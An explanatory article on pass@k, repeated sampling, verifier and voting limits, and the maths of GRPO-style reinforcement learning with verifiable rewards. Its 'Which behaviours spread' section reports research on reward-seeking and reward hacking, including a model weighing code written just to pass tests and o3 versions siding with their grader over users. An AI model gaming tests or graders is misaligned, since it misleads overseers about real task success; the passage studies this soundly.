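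Models are especially likely to accept wrong answers that they wrote themselves. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own. At the top of this range, the 10% acceptance rate in the example above would become 49%, and the share of accepted answers that are correct would fall from 77% to 41%.

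Better answers can also be harder to judge. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to very difficult mathematics problems, three models all spotted a weaker model's errors more easily than those of stronger models. And for some problems, checking an answer is hardly easier than finding it. For example, to check that the primes below 20 add up to 77, a model has to add them again.

Some researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for a different quantity. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it as the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, minus the share for which a checker selects a correct answer. A large gap in this sense means that the checker is poor at selecting correct answers.

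### Unreliable answers and consistent errors

More attempts help if each one has a reasonable chance of being correct. If an unreliable model answers correctly in 40% of its attempts, ten attempts will include at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time, and a verifier can then pick it out. But if a model has what people might call a false belief, and counts 1 as a prime in 99.9% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts avoids this mistake is only about 1%.

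*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the greedy one. Taking the most common answer then gives the same wrong answer.

A model can often be wrong even when most of its samples agree. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The paper's own experiments show that reasoning makes wrong answers more consistent. A chain of thought can therefore help a model avoid slips in a long calculation but still lead it to the same wrong conclusion every time.

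*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) explains why combining several attempts works for reasoning but not for recalling facts. Gaps in knowledge cause similar errors in every sample, while other errors vary from one sample to the next.

A model that is consistently wrong may still be able to produce the correct answer. If it gives that answer in 3% of attempts, there is about a 63% chance that 15 attempts will all be wrong. A different prompt may also lead the model to give the correct answer.

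## Measuring success over repeated attempts

The standard measure of success over repeated attempts is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a set of problems, researchers work out pass@k for each problem and then take the average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give three programming problems as examples. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solved them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. The formula turns these into the following values:

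| Success rate p | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | about 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Pass@10 has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Putting the average success rate of 36% into the formula would give a pass@10 of 99% instead of 63%, because extra attempts at an easy problem don't help solve a hard one. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that averaging first overstates the result whenever problems differ in difficulty.

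*Coverage* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in a stated number of attempts. Pass@k is the expected coverage from k attempts, and many papers use the two terms interchangeably.

The formula assumes that every attempt starts afresh. This is true when software samples another answer to the same prompt, but an AI agent that edits files can leave changes that carry over to its next attempt. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) therefore ran every attempt at a command-line task in a new copy of the environment.

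### Estimating pass@k from a sample

Researchers do not know p, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. They could sample k attempts at each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but Chen and colleagues point out that this count can vary a lot between runs. They instead sample n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts from those n that contain at least one correct attempt.

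Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Of these groups, C(n − c, k) contain only wrong attempts, so the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model makes ten attempts, one of which is correct, and the researcher wants to estimate pass@5. Of the C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups of five, C(9, 5) = 126 leave out the correct attempt. The estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5, as expected, since the correct attempt is as likely to be among the five chosen as among the five left over. If there are fewer than k wrong attempts, every group of k contains a correct one and the pass@k estimate is 1.

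The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The attempts are independent, so any group of k contains a correct one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The average over all groups therefore has this probability as its expected value.

Putting the observed success rate, c/n, into the original formula gives estimates that are too low on average. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, which would be correct if the true success rate were exactly 10%. But if a researcher repeated the ten-attempt experiment many times on a problem with that true rate, the number of successes would vary, and the estimates would average about 35%. This happens because an observed rate that is too low by chance lowers the estimate more than an equally large error in the other direction raises it. The group method's estimates would average 41%, the true value.

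Even an unbiased estimate can be inaccurate for a single problem. In the same experiment, all ten attempts fail 35% of the time, and the estimate of pass@5 is then zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 50%, so it never equals the true 41%. These errors partly cancel out over a large set of problems.

### Solved once or solved every time

Someone who relies on a model for routine work may care more about whether it succeeds every time. Researchers call the probability that all k attempts succeed pass^k, and it equals pᵏ if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates it from n attempts, c of them correct, as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only correct ones. With a success rate of 0.9, eight attempts will almost certainly include a success, but the probability that all eight succeed is 43%.

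The gap is wide even for strong models. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *FinancialAuditBench*, had eleven models fill in auditors' working papers. There were 45 tasks, each model attempted every task eight times, and an attempt passed only if it met all the grading criteria. Six of the models had these results:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
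| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 82% | 31% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 64% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% | 18% |

An average score doesn't show how consistently a model solves the same task. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have nearly the same average, but Kimi solved more than half of the tasks at least once and none of them every time. Gemini solved fewer tasks, but it solved 18% of them in all eight attempts.

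Other benchmarks contain many tasks that strong models solve only sometimes. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), with 25 banking tasks and eight attempts at each, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none in all eight attempts, while an Opus model solved 17 at least once and six in all eight. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks on the first attempt, 18 within three attempts, and ten in all three.

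### Choosing one answer from many

A high pass@k is useful in practice only if someone can find a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best attempt. For code with a good set of tests, running the tests can find a correct attempt. When there is no reliable verifier, people often use majority voting instead, which returns the most common final answer.

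Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Suppose a model answers 78 to the prime-number question in 50% of attempts, gives the correct answer, 77, in 20%, and gives other numbers in the remaining 30%. Among 100 attempts, about 20 will be correct, so pass@100 is practically 100%. But about 50 will answer 78, so the vote will almost certainly return 78. A single attempt has a 20% chance of being correct, so voting makes the final answer less reliable in this case.

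Bay and Yearick show that this limits how much voting can improve accuracy. With more attempts, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each problem. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which that answer is correct, while coverage can keep rising.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the resulting gap on 128 problems from MATH. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% as the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000. They also tried to select one answer per problem by voting, by taking the answer a reward model scored highest, and by weighting the votes with the reward model's scores. The best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

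Choosing an attempt with a verifier can work better than voting, but the result depends on the verifier. Suvarna and colleagues took 32 attempts by the small model Qwen3.5-9B at each of 100 command-line tasks and asked several models to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. A random pick would have been right 42.0% of the time, and a perfect one 85.0%. Qwen picked correctly 54.2% of the time. GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, did so 64.6% of the time, which is about half of the possible improvement over a random pick. On one task from a harder set, only one of Qwen's 32 attempts succeeded. Qwen rated 31 of them as successes, while GLM-5.2 picked the one that worked.

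Simple rules for choosing among attempts can also help a little. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt. Generating 100 attempts per problem and picking the one with the highest average log-probability per token raised this to 44.5%. Picking one of those 100 that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%.

### How the order of two models can reverse

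Pass@k can rank two models differently depending on k. Suppose model A has a success rate of 0.9 on half of the problems and 0 on the rest, while model B has a success rate of 0.05 on every problem.

| Attempts k | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% |
| 8 | 50% | 34% |
| 14 | 50% | 51% |
| 32 | 50% | 81% |
| 256 | 50% | about 100% |

Model A is far ahead with one attempt, but it soon solves every problem it can and stays at 50%. Model B overtakes it at the fourteenth attempt. A is the better choice for someone who will read only one answer, and B is better for someone who has a reliable verifier and can run hundreds of attempts.

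In the audit, Grok 4.6 was ahead of GPT-6 Astra with one attempt, 47% to 44%, but behind with eight, 64% to 76%. On 45 tasks, the lead with one attempt is less than two tasks, so it may be chance. The gap at eight attempts is five tasks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that pass@1 and coverage at large k can move in opposite directions, so training can cause a similar reversal between two versions of one model.

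### How coverage grows with more attempts

In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested how much models could solve with repeated attempts on five sets of tasks: GSM8K word problems, MATH competition problems, formal proofs, competitive programming, and SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real faults in software projects. Two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in the first four sets. On SWE-bench Lite, where an attempt is much longer, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each problem.

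Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system then available solved 43% with a single attempt. Some weak models gained even more, such as the very small Pythia-160M, which went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. But the Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts, possibly because they had seen less code in training.

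Extra attempts with a cheaper model could also save money. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per problem with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks, the negative logarithm of coverage followed a power law, a·k⁻ᵇ, in the number of attempts k, so each tenfold increase in attempts divided it by the same factor. When coverage is high, the negative logarithm is almost equal to the share of problems unsolved.

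In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this is puzzling. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k and therefore much faster than a power law. They confirmed the exponential fall using Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The average over problems can still follow a power law if many problems have very small success rates.

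In the simplest case, problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average probability that all k attempts at a problem fail is then 1/(k + 1), which is about 9% for 10 attempts, 1% for 100 and 0.1% for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore cuts failures roughly tenfold. Easy problems are solved almost at once, since a problem with a success rate of 0.5 has only a 0.1% chance of being unsolved after 10 attempts. But a problem with a success rate of 0.001 has a 37% chance of being unsolved after 1,000. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems have a success rate of around 1/k or less, so how quickly failures decline depends on how many such problems there are.

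Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls as k⁻ᵇ for large k. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. With b = 0.5, for example, cutting the unsolved share tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts. The power law therefore describes the mix of problems in a benchmark as much as the model, and a benchmark without problems that are very hard for that model would not produce one.

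The unbiased estimate of pass@k exists only for k up to the number of attempts made, so results for larger k have to be forecast. A common method is to fit a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains why these forecasts are often inaccurate. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and the power law may appear only at values of k beyond those tested. Kazdan and colleagues instead use a beta distribution to estimate how success rates vary across problems, and calculate pass@k from that. They also make more attempts on the problems that seem hardest. Their forecasts came much closer to the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem. However, a beta distribution gives no weight to a success rate of exactly zero, so these forecasts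 always approach 100% as k grows, even if the model can't solve some of the problems at all.

Coverage can also level off early. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved 29% with one attempt, 39% with four, 45% with 16 and 46% with 32. The gain from doubling the attempts shrank from 5.4 percentage points to 1.5. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, but could not rule out very slow growth without a limit.

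### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, guessing alone can produce a high pass@k. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks one of these 1,000 numbers at random is right with probability 0.001 on each attempt, and the probability that it is right at least once in 1,024 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%. On an exam of 30 problems, it would find the correct answer to about 19 on average without doing any mathematics. A model that could narrow each answer down to 100 candidates and guess among them would find the correct answer to nearly every problem in the same number of attempts.

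Lucky guesses are a much bigger problem with multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons. Guessing is very unlikely to succeed on FrontierMath, where answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that excludes most guesses. Cover@τ is the share of problems that a model answers correctly in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At a threshold of 1%, the random guesser on the AIME would score practically zero. But the choice of threshold affects the ranking just as the choice of k does. Model B scores 100% and model A 50% at a threshold of 1%, while at a threshold of 50%, B scores zero and A still scores 50%.

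Reading the reasoning can also reveal guesses. Brown and colleagues checked 105 chains of thought in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the stored answer to a GSM8K problem, and 96 of them followed valid steps. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the model's coverage on GSM8K, though these problems are easy compared with those on the AIME.

Verifier errors also add up over many attempts. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing the tests, a model that writes only wrong programs has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same program.

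### When every attempt fails

If a model fails n times in a row, its success rate may be zero or merely small. A model with success rate p would fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is at least 5% when p is no more than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This gives the 3/n rule that Wang and colleagues used, an upper limit on the success rate with 95% confidence. The limit is 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000, and it never reaches zero.

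A model that solves a problem in 3% of attempts has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. On a benchmark of 100 such problems, about five will therefore still be unsolved after 100 attempts at each, even though they are no harder for the model than the others.

Epoch AI tested this by picking ten problems that no model had solved in any run and giving GPT-5 100 more attempts at each. Every attempt failed. With the original 32 runs, that makes 132 failures per problem, which puts the success rate on each below about 2.3%. Epoch AI notes that if a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right half of the time, it solves the problem about 0.1% of the time. The model would fail all 132 attempts at such a problem 88% of the time, although Epoch AI would still count the problem as one the model can solve.

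A model can also fail a problem repeatedly because the stored answer is wrong. The larger Llama 3 model solved every GSM8K problem in Brown and colleagues' sample except one with an incorrect stored answer, which it failed 10,000 times in a row.

FrontierMath had the same trouble on a larger scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that repeated runs of all the models it had tested would solve at most 70% of the problems. Allowing for errors in another 10%, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some problems that seemed out of reach in 2025 probably had errors that would have kept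 the verifier from accepting a correctly reasoned answer.

### Settings and sample sizes

A model's success rate depends on its sampling settings. For one small version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of many has to be correct. Comparing two models at a single temperature can therefore favour one at small k and the other at large k.

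The amount of reasoning can matter even more. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the audit tasks at five levels of reasoning effort. It passed 24% of attempts at the lowest level, 44% at the medium level and 71% at the highest. At the highest level it would have ranked above Claude Opus 5.5 in the table of results, but Opus, like most of the models, ran at medium effort. Length limits also affect scores. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath with Epoch AI's usual limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with ten times that limit.

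The prompt also affects p, and so does the program that extracts answers, as Lambert and colleagues found on MATH. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) therefore separates wrong responses on MATH500 into format errors and reasoning errors.

Many attempts at each problem do not make up for a small number of problems. On an AIME exam with 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted each problem on the 2025 exam 780 times. This is enough to measure the success rate on each problem accurately, but there are still only 30 problems. Bay and Yearick compare attempts at the same problem to members of the same household in a survey, who tend to give similar answers. Model A, for example, almost always succeeds on half of the problems and never on the others. Its average score on 30 randomly drawn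 problems would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, however many attempts it made at each.

Pass@k also describes only the current model. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), it "neither predicts nor bounds" what the model can do after further training. Epoch AI nevertheless thinks later models are more likely to solve a problem reliably if some model has already solved it once. There is reason to expect this when training rewards correct attempts. With 16 rollouts per problem, model B would produce at least one correct rollout on 56% of the problems in each round, and the training could reward it. Training would have nothing to reward on the half of the problems that model A never solves.

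## How rewarding correct attempts raises the success rate

RLVR raises a model's success rate on a problem by making its correct rollouts more probable. The speed and size of the increase depend largely on the initial rate.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a model attempts the prime-number question eight times and gets 77 once. An update with GRPO, the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, then works as follows:

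1. The verifier gives the correct rollout a reward of 1 and the other seven a reward of 0.
2. The software subtracts the group's mean reward, 1/8 or 0.125, from each reward. This leaves 0.875 for the correct rollout and −0.125 for each of the others.
3. It divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The results, about +2.65 and −0.38, are the rollouts' *advantages*.
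4. It changes the weights to raise the log-probability of the tokens in the correct rollout and lower that of the tokens in the others, in proportion to the advantages.

If seven of the eight rollouts had been correct, each correct one would have an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describes this as an adaptive weighting. A success counts for more than a failure on problems that the model usually fails, and for less on problems that it usually solves.

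Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. A wrong rollout may list the primes correctly and then add them incorrectly, and the update will still lower the probability of the list. These errors tend to cancel out over many groups, because correct rollouts contain the right list more often than wrong ones do.

Training software often adjusts the model several times using one batch of rollouts, and GRPO limits how far these adjustments can go. Once a correct rollout's probability has risen by a set fraction since the batch was sampled, say 20%, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective. The same applies to lowering the probability of a wrong rollout. GRPO can also include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training.

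### The policy gradient

The success rate p can be written as a sum over all possible rollouts y,

p = Σ π(y) r(y)

where π(y) is the model's probability of producing y and r(y) is the reward, 1 or 0. To raise p, the software needs its gradient, which shows how p responds to a small change in each weight. It can't add up every possible rollout. But the reward of a given rollout does not depend on the weights, so only π(y) changes, and the gradient of π(y) equals π(y) times the gradient of log π(y). Therefore

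∇p = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

This is an average over rollouts drawn from the model, so the software can estimate it from a sample. The software multiplies each rollout's reward by the gradient of that rollout's log-probability, then averages the results. A rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the update acts on tokens. Reinforcement learning researchers call a model's way of choosing actions its *policy* and this formula the *policy gradient*.

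With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula as it stands uses only the correct rollouts. Subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities of all rollouts always add up to one and the gradient of their sum is therefore zero. A b close to p usually makes the estimate less noisy, and GRPO uses the group's mean reward. (That mean includes the rollout's own reward, which makes the expected update smaller by a factor of (n − 1)/n for a group of n, but does not change its direction.)

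The invented probabilities from the first section, where only a list of primes that begins with 2 leads to 77, show how this corrects a mistake in the middle of a response. The gradient for each opening's softmax score is the opening's probability times the difference between the success rate after that opening and the overall success rate:

| Opening | Probability | Success rate after it | Gradient for its score |
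|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.24 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.06 |

If an update adds exactly these amounts to the scores, the probability of opening with 2 rises from 60% to about 69%. The verifier checked only the final number, and nobody had to trace the mistake to the first item of the list.

### How the starting success rate affects the speed

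The effect of the starting point is easiest to see if the model has one adjustable number for a problem, the log-odds of success, θ = log(p/(1 − p)). The derivative of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p. A share p of rollouts are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, so the expected gradient is p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, about 0.01 at 1% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. It is small near zero because the model rarely samples a success to learn from, and small near 100% because there are hardly any failures left to remove. Progress at the low end is slowed further because, when the success rate p is very small, a given rise in the log-odds adds very little to p.

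With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the expected gradient to √(p(1 − p)), which falls off much less steeply. The table gives the approximate number of updates needed to reach a success rate of 50% if each update raises the log-odds by a tenth of the expected gradient:

| Starting success rate | Without dividing | With dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 | 50 |
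| 1% | 1,080 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 10,100 | 630 |

These figures apply when the group is large enough to estimate the standard deviation well. With eight rollouts and a success rate of 0.1%, nearly every group contains only failures, and dividing by the standard deviation makes the expected update about 3 times larger, not 32 times larger as in the formula for large groups.

With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation also makes training maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p over the problems, rather than the average of p. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a rise in success rate from 1% to 2% on one problem, or from 98% to 99%, counts about four times as much as a rise from 50% to 51% on another.

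The extra weight on rare successes has a drawback when the verifier checks only the final answer, because rare successes are the most likely to be lucky guesses. GRPO gives a single success in a group of 16 an advantage of about +3.9, the largest possible for that group size, whether the answer came from a guess or a sound solution.

### Groups that carry no signal

If all the rollouts in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the policy gradient. With independent rollouts, the probability that a group of n contains both successes and failures is

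1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate p | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 88% | about 100% |
| 0.5 | 99% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, it takes about 125 groups of eight on average, or 1,000 rollouts, to get one group with any signal. Larger groups do little to reduce the number of rollouts needed, because a group of 16 is about twice as likely to include a success but also uses twice as many rollouts.

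The number of attempts at each problem affects whether training finds a rare correct answer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company sampled over 100 million rollouts in four weeks of reinforcement learning, about twenty times as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. If a run of that size divided its rollouts evenly among 100,000 problems (an invented number), each problem would get 1,000. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% would then have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. With a success rate of one in a million, the chance would be about 0.1%.

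The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so problems that a model almost always solves are as uninformative as those it almost never solves. As training succeeds, every rollout is correct in more and more groups, so a set of problems that was useful at the start gradually stops improving the model. Developers can replace problems that have become too easy, but those on which no rollout succeeds need other remedies, such as hints or easier versions.

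### The odds formula

The expected gradient p(1 − p) is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so with nothing to hold it back, training on this one-number problem would push the success rate towards 100%. The penalty for moving away from the base model sets a limit. It is usually a multiple, β, of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence), which is the average, over the trained model's rollouts, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each rollout is than under the base model. The training then maximises

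p − β × (KL divergence from the base model)

Huang and colleagues give the solution to this kind of problem in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. The best distribution, π′, multiplies the base model's probability of each rollout by e^(r(y)/β) and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. It is the best because the quantity to be maximised equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of the model from π′. The first term is fixed, and the second is smallest, at zero, when the model equals π′.

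Correct rollouts have r = 1, so their probabilities grow by a factor of e^(1/β) relative to the wrong ones. The new success rate p′ therefore satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

With 1/β = 5, training multiplies the odds of success by e⁵, or about 148:

| Success rate of the base model | Success rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 0.001% | 0.15% |
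| 0 | 0 |

A model that starts with a 1% success rate stops at 60% because beyond that point the KL penalty would grow faster than the average reward. At 60%, the KL divergence is about 2.1 and the penalty is 0.42, so the reward minus the penalty is 0.18. At 100%, the divergence would be 4.6 and the penalty 0.92, leaving 0.08.

The formula multiplies the probabilities of all correct rollouts by the same factor, so a correct solution that was ten times as common as another stays ten times as common. A rollout with zero probability stays at zero. Under these assumptions, RLVR is pure sharpening, and the verifier determines which responses gain probability. Actual training may not preserve these proportions, and rare correct solutions can disappear.

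Mroueh derives a similar formula for GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the factor that multiplies the starting odds in each round of training depends on the success rate p after the previous round. This factor is e^(1/(β√(p(1 − p)))), apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. With 1/β = 5 and a starting success rate of 1%, the first round raises the rate to almost 100%, compared with 60% under the plain formula. With a much stronger penalty, β = 5, the rate oscillates, going from 1% to 7.0%, 2.2%, 3.8% and 2.8% before settling at about 3.1%. Mroueh proves that if a problem's starting success rate is between 0 and 100%, any value at which it can settle is higher than the starting one. A success rate that starts at zero stays at zero.

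Mroueh tested the theory by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K word problems in groups of 16 rollouts. The average success rate on 1,319 test questions, measured with 50 attempts at each, rose from 21% to 37.5% after one pass through the training problems. The success rate quickly approached 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and barely moved on those where it started at zero. These results fit the theory's general pattern but not its numbers. With the penalty used in this experiment, β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, which would bring any question with a measurable success rate to almost 100%. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors, and the analysis also leaves out GRPO's limits on the size of each change.

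### Shared weights

The odds formula is an idealisation because it assumes the model can change its answers to one problem without affecting its answers to any other. A real model uses the same weights for all problems, so learning on one can raise or lower its success rate on others.

In Mroueh's experiment, the whole gain on the test questions came from training on other questions. The training never rewarded a rollout on a test question, so if training on one problem had no effect on others, the success rate on the test questions would have stayed at 21%. The gain may come partly from better arithmetic and partly from more reliable habits, such as stating the final answer clearly.

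The result that a success rate of zero stays at zero therefore covers only the effect of a problem's own rewards. Practice on easier problems can make each step of a harder one more reliable, as in the example from Wang and colleagues, and the model may then solve the harder problem for the first time. The policy gradient can then reinforce that success.

Some evidence suggests that most of what a model learns in this kind of training is common to many problems. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examines how training changes a model's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that hold its weights. Each change is a sum of simple components, and the largest component alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This held across eight models and seven training algorithms. If each problem needed its own separate adjustment, a single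 component would be unlikely to capture nearly all of the gain.

### Which behaviours spread

Besides being correct or incorrect, a rollout may check its own addition, begin with a certain phrase or exploit a gap in the tests. A simplified model of training shows which of these traits become more common. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each rollout by 1 + η(r − p), where η is the size of the step. If a share q of rollouts have the trait, and their success rate is p₁ compared with p₀ for the rest, the update changes q by

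η q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)

For example, suppose 10% of rollouts check their addition and succeed 70% of the time, and the rest succeed 50% of the time. With η = 0.5, one update raises the share that check from 10% to 10.9%. Population biologists describe the spread of a favourable gene with an equation of the same form. As with genes, a trait can spread without causing success. If careful solutions happen to begin with "Okay", that word will become more common too.

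A rare trait spreads slowly at first, even if it is very useful, because q is small. Rewards therefore tend to favour behaviours that are already common, which Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer dynamics".

In December 2026, Apollo Research published a more general account with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, mainly to find out which pressures spread unwanted traits. The framework predicts that with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task.

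One such strategy is reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026, *Alex Meinke's Shortform*) defines as actively reasoning about what would lead to high reward and then acting accordingly. It differs from reward hacking, which is getting high reward through actions the designers did not intend. For example, a model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it considers writing a program just to pass the tests, then decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

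A trick that works on only one of 100 kinds of task earns rewards in about 1% of the training, while reasoning about the grader may help with all 100. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training tasks are varied enough.

The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI taught four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of a training run without safety training, that their grader wanted one thing and that someone else, such as their users, wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a course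 project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that RLVR doesn't always lead to reward-seeking.

### How much the starting probability matters

A model with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to get its first correct one, which is eight attempts when p is 1/8 and 1,000 when p is 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind for sharpening. Their reward is the model's own log-probability, so the aim is to make the model reliably give the response to which the base model assigns the highest probability.

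They define the *coverage coefficient*, C, as the average over prompts of 1 divided by the base model's probability of that response. A high value is bad, and despite its name, C does not measure the share of problems solved. Replacing that probability with the success rate gives the same quantity for correct answers. The three Codex problems with success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 have reciprocals of about 1.1, 5.9 and 200, which average 69. Nearly all of this comes from the hardest problem, and a single problem with a success rate of zero would make the average infinite.

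Their theorem concerns any method that learns about the base model only by sampling responses and reading off their probabilities. To put more than half of the probability on the target response for all but a share ε of prompts, such a method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

C × log|Π| / (ε² × (1 + log(C/ε)))

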